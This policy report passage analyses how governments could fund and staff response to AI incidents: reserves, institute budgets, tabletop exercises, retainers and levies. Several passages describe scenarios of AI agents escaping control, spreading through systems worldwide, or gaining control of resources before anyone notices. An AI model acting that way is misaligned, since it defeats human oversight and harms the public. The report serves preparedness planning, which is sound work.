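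FEMA has used reservists for decades. They receive federal pay only while deployed, and the agency expects them to be ready to leave within 24 to 48 hours of a call. That is fast enough for most of a hurricane response but too slow to contain an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

GAO reported in 2023 that FEMA had about 11,400 disaster staff, including both full-time staff and reservists, at the start of the 2022 fiscal year. This was about 65% of its target of 17,670. On the first day of the 2025 hurricane season, according to GAO, only 12% of FEMA's incident management staff were available to deploy. GAO also found that when deployments peaked in October 2017, 54% of the staff were working in roles FEMA did not rate them as qualified for.

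These figures show that an established reserve can still be short of people when it is busy. Like GAO's contract audits, they don't measure how much longer disaster victims waited as a result. FEMA set the staffing target itself, so part of the gap may exist because the target was ambitious. The number of available staff is also low partly because many are already working, which is the reserve's purpose.

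Congress extended military-style job protection to FEMA reservists in 2022, after the count of 11,400, so the 35% gap doesn't show that such protection fails. But job protection doesn't help someone whose colleagues would resent the absence or whose own company is in trouble.

The National Disaster Medical System sends civilian doctors and nurses to disasters as temporary federal employees. Most of its members work in ordinary hospitals. When a hurricane hits one region, hospitals elsewhere can release staff for a couple of weeks, but in a pandemic, sending a nurse to one city takes her away from patients in another. Even without a pandemic, GAO concluded in 2020 that the system had too few trained responders, after hurricanes in 2017 had forced the health department to rely on other departments for medical staff. If a flaw affected every AI developer at once, an AI reserve would have the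 same problem as the medical system in a pandemic, because its members' regular employers would need them too.

The WHO checks whole emergency medical teams against common standards rather than hiring individual doctors. Governments and charities run the teams, which bring their own equipment. The standards call for the smallest teams to arrive within a day or two, while a large field hospital may need most of a week. Johan von Schreeb and colleagues showed the need for standards when they reviewed 43 foreign field hospitals sent to four disasters between 2003 and 2005 and found that none had arrived early enough to provide emergency trauma care.

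Enrolling whole teams would suit AI incidents well. Six evaluators from one research centre who already share tools, a vetted model and a manager could probably start work sooner than six strangers. Team enrolment would also secure the employer's consent in advance, at least formally. But a whole team can share a conflict of interest or be busy at the same time.

Cyber reserves are the closest match in subject, but there is less evidence about them. Ohio passed a law in 2019 to set up a reserve of vetted volunteers under the head of its National Guard. The governor can call them into paid state service to help local governments and other victims of cyberattacks. There is too little public information about how quickly they arrive, or what share of the planned posts the state has filled, to judge how well the model works.

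Michigan's volunteer cyber corps, founded in 2013, could originally deploy only after the governor declared an emergency, and it was never called out under that rule. In 2017 the state changed the law so that the corps could help without a declaration. The federal cyber fund has a similar problem. It has $80 million, but no declaration has been made. A reserve that can't respond to small incidents also doesn't get the practice it needs for large ones.

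### What the US has set up for AI

In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that, according to the White House fact sheet, establishes an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of top experts from outside government. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes private-sector specialists helping federal agencies as needed. This sounds much like the proposed Reserve Corps.

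The Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, was given the job of setting up the reserve, according to Small Wars Journal. It wasn't one of the four homes the researchers compared. Its advantage is that it can create new Schedule A exceptions without asking Congress. But it can't raise pay beyond what the law allows, and it has no incident responders of its own, so a second agency will presumably have to train the reservists and decide where to send them.

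Carahsoft, which sells technology to the government, lists the reserve among the tasks due within 120 days of the memorandum, so the deadline passed by the end of October. There is no public sign so far that the reserve has enrolled or called up anyone. The reserve belongs to the national security system, so any such activity may be secret, but outsiders can't yet count it as working capacity.

The US Tech Force has got further. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes it as a programme announced in late 2025, under which nearly 30 AI companies place about 1,000 employees in government departments for two years each. An executive order in June 2026 called for it to expand and bring in more security specialists. Robles (2026) reports in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* that it had brought in about 500 engineers by mid-November.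 That is about half the planned number in roughly a year.

These engineers already have daily work in their departments, so they aren't a surge force. They could still be very useful in an incident, because they have their passes and computers and know whom to call. An agency could build a small reserve at almost no extra cost by listing those with security skills and agreeing with their managers when it may borrow them. Those on loan from AI companies would need the same conflict-of-interest checks as anyone else.

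The Army went further in June 2025, when it made four technology executives part-time reserve officers, including executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir. They serve as senior advisers, and four people don't add much capacity. But this shows that the government can bring in busy people from AI companies when it wants to.

The AI task force that President Trump announced in October has 120 days to analyse and report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Its report could recommend a way to run the new reserve, but the task force isn't a team of responders.

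### If AI agents do the technical work

All these plans assume that human experts will do most of the analysis, which is already becoming doubtful. Hugging Face used a model to analyze the attack logs in hours instead of days. The independent investigators of the breach used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, whereas six days' work by three people would cost $90,000 even at $5,000 a day each. An agency that had recruited experts but not arranged access to models would have been poorly prepared.

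AI agents could also help when twenty clients need the same forensic firm at once. An agency with enough computing power can run more copies of a model without asking an employer to release staff. If agents keep improving, a government that spends three years building a reserve of log analysts may find that people no longer do that work.

Faster analysis does less to speed up the rest of the response. Suppose an investigation takes ten days of reading logs and two days of getting permission, gaining access to systems and deciding what to do. If agents read the logs 20 times faster, the total falls from 12 days to two and a half. Doubling the agents' speed would then save only another six hours, while halving the time for permission, access and decisions would save a whole day. People with the ability and legal authority to make those decisions become more important as analysis speeds up.

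Someone also has to decide which model to trust. A model from the developer whose agents caused the incident might have the same flaw as those agents, and responders may have to shut down the model they are using. An AI system inside the affected network could be compromised. As with forensic suppliers, an agency therefore needs at least two vetted models from different developers, running on computers that the incident hasn't touched. It also needs people skilled enough to check a sample of the results by hand.

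The objection is strong against recruiting hundreds of people to read logs, and gets stronger with every new model, but it is much weaker against a small reserve of experts who can question an agent's conclusions, negotiate with a developer's engineers and explain the risk to a minister. Nobody knows how quickly the work will change, so the reserve's managers should review the list of skills every year and move money from people to computing power when it does. Clearing 95 reservists costs about $500,000, so the government wouldn't lose much if it needed only 30 of them.

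## What exercises and scenario studies have found

No AI incident has yet overwhelmed a government, so researchers have to use hypothetical incidents to study what a government would run short of. Some write a set of scenarios and rate what each would require. Others give officials a fictional crisis and record where they have difficulty.

### Sixty-five capabilities, thirteen ratings

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues in Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce tried the first approach on four kinds of threat: loss of control, in which people can no longer constrain an AI system; the use of AI to concentrate power; biological attacks; and cyberattacks.

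To avoid imagining the same crisis repeatedly, the team sorted the scenarios for each threat by three yes-or-no questions. For cyberattacks, they asked whether anyone intended the harm, whether access to the AI capability was concentrated in a few hands, and whether the system acted without human approval. The team looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations of answers.

A capability, in this study, is an action that a government can take on a target. For example, "contain" is an action and "deployment" is a target, so one capability is cutting off a model that is already in use. The team listed 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, which makes 1,820 pairs to assess. For each pair, raters answer three yes-or-no questions, called gates:

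- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it because nothing else could take its place?

They also score the capability from 1 to 3 on how much it would change the outcome and, separately, on how much it would harm others.

The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The raters judged that a government would generally have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. The gap between what the scenarios demanded and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological attacks (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where existing institutions could do some of the work.

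Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If a government has a 90% chance of having each one ready, and the chances are independent, it has a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of having all 12. A government that buys an excellent forensic contract may therefore gain little if it can't also shut down the servers. But scenarios within one threat differed about as much as the threats did, so other losses of control may need fewer capabilities.

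Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the prioritisation rules tested. Under a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop the crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while cutting off a deployed model qualified in 32%, the most of any capability. Coordination therefore seems to help in many crises but rarely to stop one by itself.

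The individual percentages deserve little weight because the researchers did the scoring themselves, covered a fifth of their list, and assumed a generic, competent government without checking what any real government can do. The broad pattern is more believable because governments have responded to epidemics and cyberattacks before but have never had to contain an escaped AI system.

### What slowed the players

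In a tabletop exercise, a small group talks through a fictional crisis under time pressure. In *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, Borchers (2026) describes these exercises as much lighter than technical ones on a simulated network, and useful for both managers and engineers.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise at RAND. The players acted as the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president on national security. They first learned that a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

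The players struggled most to work out who had attacked. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war and require the United States to prepare for Chinese action around Taiwan. An escaped AI agent would instead require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks, and a government can hardly do both. Some steps made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening cyber defences around critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A fund should therefore also be able to pay for these basic defences before anyone knows the cause. The week's delay in the scenario was realistic, since OpenAI took about nine days after the first theft of secrets to connect its agents with the Hugging Face breach.

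The players also wanted to shut down the most dangerous systems and leave the rest running, but they didn't know which systems were vulnerable or whether a selective shutdown was possible. They asked for experts who could analyse an AI model quickly, but were unsure whether the experts should work for the government or come from AI companies.

Shamir and colleagues observed similar problems in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing. They couldn't decide what to protect first because they had no assessment of which infrastructure was most exposed. Negotiations with other countries also moved too slowly. Extra responders would not have solved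 another problem, which was that the fictional government had publicly funded FlowGPT's developer and would have to admit a mistake if it acted against the company.

Players in another simulation, about artificial general intelligence in China, had to decide how much to trust incomplete intelligence and what response would be proportionate, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*.

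In June 2024 CISA held the first US government AI incident exercise with industry, in which more than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies spent four hours practising sharing information about an incident. The exercise helped the agency and the companies work out whom to contact, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Participants in a second exercise tried out a draft of the agency's playbook for AI security incidents, which it published in January 2025, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. A contact list is a cheap improvement, but neither exercise tested whether anyone could pay for or send a response team.

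### Gaps that researchers found without a game

Wasil and colleagues examined the US government's ability in 2024 to handle three hypothetical emergencies. In one, an AI system escapes human control while automating research. In another, a company insider helps a foreign government steal a model's weights. In the third, people use a model with publicly available weights to develop a biological weapon.

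The paper recommends that the government halt the work, secure the model's weights and convene experts in the first two days after detecting the runaway research. The first two steps depend mainly on legal authority. The paper also concludes that the government should focus on preventing theft of the weights, because it would have few options afterwards. That is a good reason not to spend much on containing leaks, but the government would still need a way to pay for the months of defence that would follow a theft.

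Three of the paper's ten recommendations would directly give officials better information: regular interviews with AI companies' staff, a hotline with trained experts, and government auditors inside the companies. Others include emergency drills and a clearer division of responsibility between agencies.

Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that governments and developers still had no shared framework for recognising a loss of control. Detection depended on pre-release tests and developers' own monitoring, with few outside checks. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. Even a standby team that arrives within an hour can't make up for a problem going unnoticed for weeks.

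CNAS is concerned about weak links between agencies, AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure. AI companies often know little about critical infrastructure and have limited experience working with government. CNAS also proposes a board to investigate AI incidents afterwards, with full-time members and the power to demand evidence.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board completed three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. During its last investigation, into Chinese intrusions at telecommunications companies, firms became reluctant to share information. The board had no power to compel them, and hiring more investigators would not have fixed this.

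The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, held in London in December 2025, with 36 experts from 12 countries. Under the heading "Response capacity exists on paper only", it reports that many organisations have plans they have never tested, and that staff forget their training or learn procedures that soon go out of date. Uncertainty about who is in charge wastes time during a crisis. The experts also pointed out that AI safety institutes have no enforcement powers, and that the regulators who do often lack the institutes' technical knowledge.

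The summary lists ideas that had notable support in the discussion, not a consensus. Readers can't tell which comments came from people who had managed a real incident. The summary is useful mainly because people from government, industry and research named the same problems as the other studies.

### Money, people, authority or information?

| Study | Information | Authority | People and technical means | Money |
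|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mengesha and colleagues | Checks on developers' claims | A lead body for each kind of crisis | Means of containment | Not rated |
| Smith and colleagues | Who attacked, and which systems are vulnerable | A plan for selective shutdowns | Fast analysis of AI models | Not a main issue |
| Shamir and colleagues | Independent facts about the model | A threshold for a national crisis | Independent evaluators | Not a main issue |
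| Wasil and colleagues | Regular reports from inside AI companies | Clear roles for agencies | An emergency unit | Not a main issue |
| Somani and colleagues | Agreed warning signs | A threshold for an emergency response | Better containment methods | Not a main issue |
| CNAS | Better links with AI companies | Power to demand evidence | More experts at CAISI | A larger CAISI budget |
| The Future Society | Records of which systems are in use | Clear leadership and emergency powers | Experts at regulators | Part of a general call for resources |

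The studies most consistently find a shortage of information, followed closely by a shortage of authority. They also find too few experts, mostly because officials need help interpreting the evidence rather than a large workforce. This matches the real incidents so far, in which most of the companies' delay came before anyone understood what was happening.

Funding may be a bigger obstacle in a real incident than these findings suggest, since they rarely mention money. In an exercise, a player acting as a cabinet minister can order an agency to bring in forensic analysts without anyone having to find the budget line, sign a contract or wait for a security clearance. The exercises therefore skip the delays that a contingency fund and standby contracts are meant to remove.

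The categories also overlap, because independent information costs money. CNAS estimates that a well-funded CAISI would need $59.2 million: $34.2 million for 100 staff, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. One log search on the scale of OpenAI's could use up the computing budget. Still, most of the $59.2 million would be ordinary yearly spending that has to start well before an incident. Overall, these studies support standing capacity more strongly than a contingency fund.

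### Why invented crises can exaggerate a need

A scenario describes what a government would need if a particular crisis happened, but not how often it will happen. Suppose half the scenarios in a set require a specialist in containing escaped models, and a crisis like one of them has a 2% chance of happening each year. If the scenarios are equally likely, the agency needs the specialist in about 1% of years. By the capacity rule, a retainer of $50,000 a year is worth paying only if lacking the specialist in such a crisis would cost at least $5 million. The loss may well be that large, but counting scenarios can't show that it is.

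The choice of scenarios can also make a government look less prepared. When more than one scenario fitted the same set of answers, Mengesha and colleagues chose the more severe one. They also rated each capability as if the earlier capabilities it depends on were missing, which probably makes improvisation look harder. In RAND's exercises, the crisis usually gets worse in the second turn. Wasil and colleagues concede that their detailed story of an AI takeover is "quite unlikely" when taken alone.

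Players in RAND's exercise had little reason to limit their requests. The exercise was designed to find out which capabilities they wished they had, and it put no prices on them. A player who asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care didn't have to give up anything else. A group of budget officials might also have asked for less. Analysts from RAND and other organisations filled 33 of the 50 places in the four runs, and RAND chose many of the officials for their work on or interest in AI policy.

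Testing plans against real events avoids some of these problems. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) does this with ten past incidents. But past incidents have been comparatively mild, so testing against them could make a government look better prepared than it is.

### What a live drill would add

In a live drill, people carry out the response instead of describing it. West and Gologorsky (2026) argue in *Train as you fight* that government agencies need realistic, military-style exercises because plans and checklists don't reveal practical weaknesses. Their article is a commentary, not a study, but the argument is plausible. FEMA's tarpaulin deadline looked fine on paper but was unenforceable, and a drill that required an actual delivery would have exposed the problem.

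For an AI incident, a drill could test the whole chain of decisions as well as the forensic firm's response to a call-out. It could begin with an ambiguous alert to an on-call official early on a Sunday. Observers would record when the official authorised the first payment, when a supplier accepted the job, when the first analyst logged in to a practice network, and when the analysts found evidence the organisers had planted. The organisers could also have ten clients call the same forensic firm at once, to see whether it had promised the same people to all of them.

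Drills could test the value of advance funding directly. An agency might run 20 drills, randomly assigning half to use a contingency fund and a standby contract and the rest to use ordinary emergency purchasing. The difference in arrival times would estimate how many hours the arrangements save. None of the studies described here measures this. RAND may try a cheaper version by giving future players a capability that earlier players lacked, such as rapid attribution, and seeing how much it helps.

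EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that the G7 countries intend to practise for AI risks to the financial system, though as of October they had not announced a date. Finance ministries control much of the emergency money, so the organisers could include them, ask them to release some of it during the exercise, and time how long that takes.

A drill can't reproduce the pressure of a real emergency, and staff may respond faster if they suspect a drill is coming. Organisers who use a real AI agent as the attacker, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its hacking exercise, also have to keep it isolated, or they may cause a real incident.

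## Which arrangements fit AI incidents, and what exists already

The officials in those exercises mostly lacked facts about the AI models involved. The American and British governments each pay an institute to gather such facts by testing models. By early December 2026, neither had announced a fund that would open when an AI incident begins.

### An American institute with a small budget

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is the main point of contact between the US government and AI companies. It describes its work as testing, research with industry, and voluntary agreements and standards. This is standing capacity, because staff who have already tested a model can advise on it within hours of an incident.

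Congress gave the centre $10 million for the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the centre's actual budget at about $15 million, because a federal technology fund lent it another $10 million over two years. NIST as a whole received $1.85 billion, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for more. The centre's $10 million was about half a percent of that total.

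On 25 June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits later spending, so Congress would still have to vote the money each year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's chairman also supported a higher amount (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the low figure to a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which is $20 million for this centre.

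The White House asked for $27 million for 2027, including $16 million for faster testing of new models and related work. IFP points out that officials wrote this request before the spring's jump in AI models' hacking ability. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that senators published their own draft spending bills on 12 November, but Congress has not settled the 2027 budget. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that the temporary law now funding the government expires on 11 December. Such laws generally bar agencies from starting new programmes, so a standby contract for AI incidents might have to wait.

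### What a bigger centre would cost

IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do all the readiness work assigned to it in the US AI Action Plan. Developing tests and standards would take $24.6 million, running the tests and monitoring the field $13.7 million, sharing results and working on international standards $10.2 million, and bringing experts into government $3.5 million. Support staff, overheads, contractors and computing make up the rest. A minimal version would cost $26 million, but that wouldn't cover the work of adding AI incident response to industry standards.

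The estimate allows surprisingly little for computing. IFP sets computing at 8% of the amount spent on staff and overheads, and contracts and grants at 10%. If *b* is the amount spent on staff and overheads, then

1.18 × *b* = $84 million, so *b* = $71.2 million.

That leaves about $5.7 million for computing and $7.1 million for contracts and grants. One log search like OpenAI's, valued at $4–15 million, could use up the whole computing budget, so a centre with more than five times today's funding would still need emergency funds for a large investigation.

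A more ambitious plan, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposes an enlarged centre that would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. It would have 80 to 150 technical staff and a very secure computing cluster for examining models' weights. In an emergency, its director could warn the president directly and convene senior national security officials. The plan also suggests that the centre work with an existing federal pilot programme on extra computing power for AI crises.

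CNAS's estimate of $59.2 million, mentioned earlier, is a little below the range of the other two. The three figures are close, which suggests that $20 million is too little for the tasks officials have in mind, but they aren't independent measurements. Each depends on how many staff its authors think a task needs, and all three organisations want a bigger centre. The estimates also cover a permanent organisation, not an emergency reserve.

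Some existing money could serve as an informal reserve. IFP suggests using the Commerce Department's Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, typically tens of millions of dollars a year, for surge capacity. NIST's managers also have discretion over roughly 70% of a $1.1 billion account that pays for its laboratories. A $6 million log search would take less than 1% of that discretionary money, though some laboratory would have to give it up. Other agencies can buy testing from CAISI, and the Department of Homeland Security could sign a testing agreement now and use it during an incident. All of these options depend on an official deciding to help, and nobody has promised the money in advance.

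More money for CAISSI wouldn't oblige anyone to take its advice. According to Transformer, no federal agency or AI company has a legal duty to listen to the centre, and it had only a peripheral role when the administration restricted two of Anthropic's models this year. The cyber agency, CISA, would need access to such models before an attack to help hospitals during it, but IFP reports that CISA still had no access to one of those models weeks after its release.

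### Britain's October package

Britain's AI Security Institute already had almost six times CAISSI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. IFP calculates that CAISSI would get $850 million a year if the US spent the same fraction of its total budget on testing AI as Britain does.

On 24 October the government published the AI measures for its autumn Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists these under security:

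- £165 million for biosecurity, including a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats;
- £120 million more for the AI Security Institute;
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI tools to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy;
- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" of defensive AI agents.

These come to £415 million. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, counts more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms together.

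The institute's £120 million ($161 million according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*) is for testing, research and technical standards. It should help ministers find out quickly what a leaked model can do. The £70 million centre suits the long defence that follows a leak, since it can look for weaknesses before a theft. The Cyber Shield's £25 million "challenge fund" is for companies developing new defences, not for emergencies.

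The biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Governments could ask for similar credits for incident response, preferably from more than one developer.

Response planning has only begun. The Cabinet Office announced on 12 October that the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government is also considering how companies should identify and report near-misses, possibly through changes to a cyber security bill now before Parliament. The announcement mentions the need for new expertise and capabilities but includes no response fund.

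Britain needs a separate fund less than the United States does, because its Treasury can already advance money for urgent spending before Parliament votes on it. The advances come from the Contingencies Fund, which the law normally limits to 2% of the previous year's authorised spending. That is far more than any AI investigation would cost. Departments still have to ask the Treasury and find suppliers, so Britain probably needs contracts and trained people more than it needs a separate fund.

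### European contracts and Chinese plans

The EU's Cybersecurity Reserve is the closest arrangement to a trigger for AI incidents, with firms already under contract and rules for requesting their help. Its money goes to responders, and none goes to victims. The reserve is also of limited use against a misbehaving model, because its contracts don't give analysts access to the developer's logs.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but a developer could comply fully and still report after containment had failed. The accompanying code of practice allows up to five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a theft of model weights, and up to two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's Solidarity Fund wouldn't fill the gap in emergency funding, since it covers natural disasters and public health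 emergencies.

China's national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, names AI security among the risks officials must manage. A draft guide from the country's cybersecurity standards committee is more detailed. It sorts incidents by severity and sets out how companies that offer generative AI services should prepare for, respond to and report them. Like the American agencies' guidance, it mainly provides procedures rather than funding for analysts or computing.

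China's Budget Law requires every level of government to set aside 1–3% of its general budget spending for disasters and other unforeseen needs. A city could presumably spend this money on an AI incident without creating a new fund, though there is no public record of anyone doing so. Because the reserve has to cover every kind of unforeseen need, it may be empty by the end of the year.

### Matching the instruments to the incidents

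Some of an instrument's strengths and weaknesses are the same in every kind of incident. The ratings below and in the table that follows are judgments based on experience with older funds, contracts and reserves.

| Instrument | Speed | Cost when idle | Ease of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent duty team | Minutes to hours | High, though staff can test models in quiet periods | Low: salaries are hard to divert |
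| Forensic retainer | Hours, if the contract guarantees it | Moderate; unused days can pay for drills | Moderate: a firm may promise the same analysts to several clients |
| Reserved computing | Hours | Very high for idle machines, low for a right to interrupt other users | Moderate: routine work can fill the machines |
| Small fund for first payments | Hours, if an on-call official can release it | Very low | Moderate: officials may pay too often, but each mistake is small |
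| Large contingency fund | Days or longer | Moderate | High: politicians may raid it, and developers may rely on it |
| Formula payout | Days to weeks | High: premiums can be several times the average payout | Moderate: attackers or victims may distort the index |
| Reserve of outside experts | A day or two at best | Low | Moderate: experts may own shares in the company involved |

How well an instrument meets the need varies more by incident.

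| Instrument | Weight leak | Agentic misuse | Control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent duty team | Good: can judge the danger if it has tested the model | Fair: too small to help many victims | Good: can question the developer from the first hour |
| Forensic retainer | Good for the break-in, little use once copies spread | Good until too many victims call at once | Good, if the developer shares its logs |
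| Reserved computing | Good: testers have to run the model | Fair: useful for very large logs | Good: needed for log searches and reruns |
| Small fund for first payments | Good: pays for early tests and takedown work | Good: pays investigators for victims who can't | Good: pays before anyone knows the cause |
| Large contingency fund | Fair: the defence lasts long enough for a vote | Fair: useful in a wave of attacks, if analysts are available | Poor, unless many systems need rebuilding |
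| Formula payout | Poor: no index detects a secret theft | Fair: a count of victims could release cash | Poor: no index captures what went wrong |
| Reserve of outside experts | Good for months of testing and repair | Fair: most victims need ordinary forensic skills | Fair: the people who know the model best often work for its developer |

The small fund does well in every column because it can be spent on whatever responders need. But a retainer alone is more useful than a fund alone, because the buyer has at least paid for the first hours.

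An agency that can afford only one arrangement should probably choose the duty team. Someone has to read the first alert, recognise that it matters and decide whom to call, and that step failed at OpenAI in May and June. Testing new models in quiet periods would keep the team in practice, which addresses the objection that permanent staff watching for rare events get bored and lose their skills.

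None of these instruments would detect a secret theft of weights, so better security at the developer would help far more in that case. In a control incident, a law letting officials order a shutdown might do more for containment than a larger budget. Public money is most clearly useful in agentic misuse, since the victims may be schools or clinics with no security staff. Formula payouts are the worst fit, because they suit at most one of the three kinds of incident.

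### An illustrative budget

A mid-sized arrangement might combine a duty team, retainers, a modest amount of computing power, a small fund and regular drills. The prices below come from existing contracts, official costs and expert estimates where possible, but the quantities are assumptions.

| Item | Assumptions | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Duty team | 10 people at $350,000 each, including overheads | $3.5 million |
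| Retained responders | 5 contracts at €400,000 each, at $1.15 to the euro | $2.3 million |
| Reserved computing | 256 GPUs for 8,760 hours at $2 an hour | $4.5 million |
| Refilling the fund | 6 first payments averaging $500,000, plus a $6 million log search every two years | $6.0 million |
| Exercises | 2 live drills using $400,000 of model access each, and 3 organisers at $350,000 | $1.9 million |
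| **Total** | | **$18.2 million** |

The staff cost is IFP's estimate for a technical employee at CAISSI. Keeping two people at a desk day and night takes 17,520 hours a year. Split among ten people, that is 1,752 hours each, about what a full-time employee works after holidays and leave. They could work on other projects only when shifts were quiet.

The assumed retainer price is the yearly ceiling in ENISA's contract for the EU's institutions. With five contracts, the agency could choose firms with different owners and subcontractors. The total would also pay for 46 responders at the $50,000 retainer price used in the earlier examples, so the two price assumptions are roughly consistent. The ceiling covers a limited amount of work, so a large incident would also require money from the fund.

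The number of GPUs is within the 128 to 512 that FAS cites as enough for evaluating advanced models. The price of $2 an hour is within the $1.33 to $5 range implied by the experts' valuation of OpenAI's search. The 256 GPUs would be suitable for testing a leaked model but far too few for a search like OpenAI's, which would keep them all busy for about 16 months. The fund therefore has to pay for extra computing in the largest cases, and the agency needs a contract that lets it interrupt a cloud company's other customers.

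The budget doesn't include the specially protected data centre that FAS wants, so the agency shouldn't use these computers to store weights that a hostile state hasn't already obtained. For a model that anyone can download, preventing theft matters less than ordinary precautions, mainly isolating the model so that responders' tests cause no harm.

The average first payment is the size of a typical WHO release. The fund would need a starting balance as well as yearly refills. With $20 million, it could pay for three log searches at $6 million each or give $500,000 to each of 40 victims, but not both. Holding that balance would cost another $800,000 a year. In a year without incidents, the agency would spend about $12 million, mostly on people and machines that could do other useful work.

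Drills would use the retained firms' unused days, so that row doesn't include analysts' fees. The $400,000 for model access is METR's estimate for the independent review of the Hugging Face breach. A cheaper drill could avoid most of that spending, but practising with real models would show whether they refuse to read attack logs.

The total is most sensitive to the price of computing. The arrangement would cost about $16 million a year if the reserved machines and the log searches were both priced at $1.33 a GPU hour, and about $29 million at $5. A reserve of 95 cleared experts would add about $500,000 at the start, plus their pay when they served and the cost of managing them.

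At $18 million a year, the arrangement would cost slightly more than CAISSI's current budget, so the $20 million in the House bill could pay for either the arrangement or the centre's existing work, but not both. The cost is still small compared with that of a serious attack. If the arrangement made a difference only once in ten years, it would have to prevent about $180 million of harm to pay for itself. UnitedHealth, which owns Change Healthcare, put its costs from the 2024 attack at about $3 billion, so preventing 6% of such a loss would be enough. That seems a modest target, although nobody has shown that faster responders would meet it.

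### Who should pay

**Taxpayers** could easily cover $18 million a year, at about 14 cents per American household. Public money is also the quickest to arrange, and the government wouldn't have to decide which companies count as AI developers. One objection is that this is unfair, since developers earn money from the models while the public pays when they go wrong. Congress also may not provide the money, since CAISSI's appropriation has stayed flat despite support from both parties and the president's science adviser.

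**A levy on developers** would make the companies that create the risk pay for preparing for it. If five leading companies shared the cost equally, each would pay about $3.6 million a year, less than the low estimate for OpenAI's log search. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. However, developers based abroad could release open-weight models and pay nothing, and a levy large enough to matter might encourage others to move abroad. Companies that pay for an agency also tend to expect influence over it.

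An equal levy gives companies no reason to be careful, because one with excellent security pays as much as one with poor security. Basing the levy on security audits, as in the proposal for AI catastrophe bonds, would help, but companies would then dispute their scores. A levy can also lapse, as the oil spill tax has.

**A pooled industry fund** would leave developers to organise the response themselves. After the Exxon Valdez spill, American oil companies financed the Marine Spill Response Corporation, a non-profit that keeps ships and equipment ready. AI developers could similarly pay for a shared team with access to all their models. They have better information than any government and could probably hire faster.

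The weakness of a pool is that its members would be paying to investigate one another. They might hesitate to call in an expensive team to investigate a competitor, or to publish findings that could lead to regulation of them all. A pool of AI companies would also be small. After a serious nuclear accident anywhere in the United States, reactor operators may each owe more than $150 million per reactor, which could raise around $15 billion from over 90 reactors. Five AI developers would each have to contribute $3 billion to match that, and the incident might already have bankrupted one of them. A pool looks much better suited to paying for shared analysts than for compensation.

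**Recovering the cost from the company at fault** gives companies the best incentive to be careful, since careful ones pay nothing. But the money comes too late for the first payment. And if attackers used a model with open weights, they may be the only ones who can fairly be charged, and they often can't be made to pay.

In the illustrative budget, only the $6 million for refilling the fund depends on incidents happening. If investigators can identify a responsible company for incidents that make up two-thirds of that cost, and the government collects half of what it asks for, it would recover about $2 million a year. The other $16 million would have to come from other sources. Cost recovery can therefore support a fund, but it can't pay to keep responders ready in a year without incidents.

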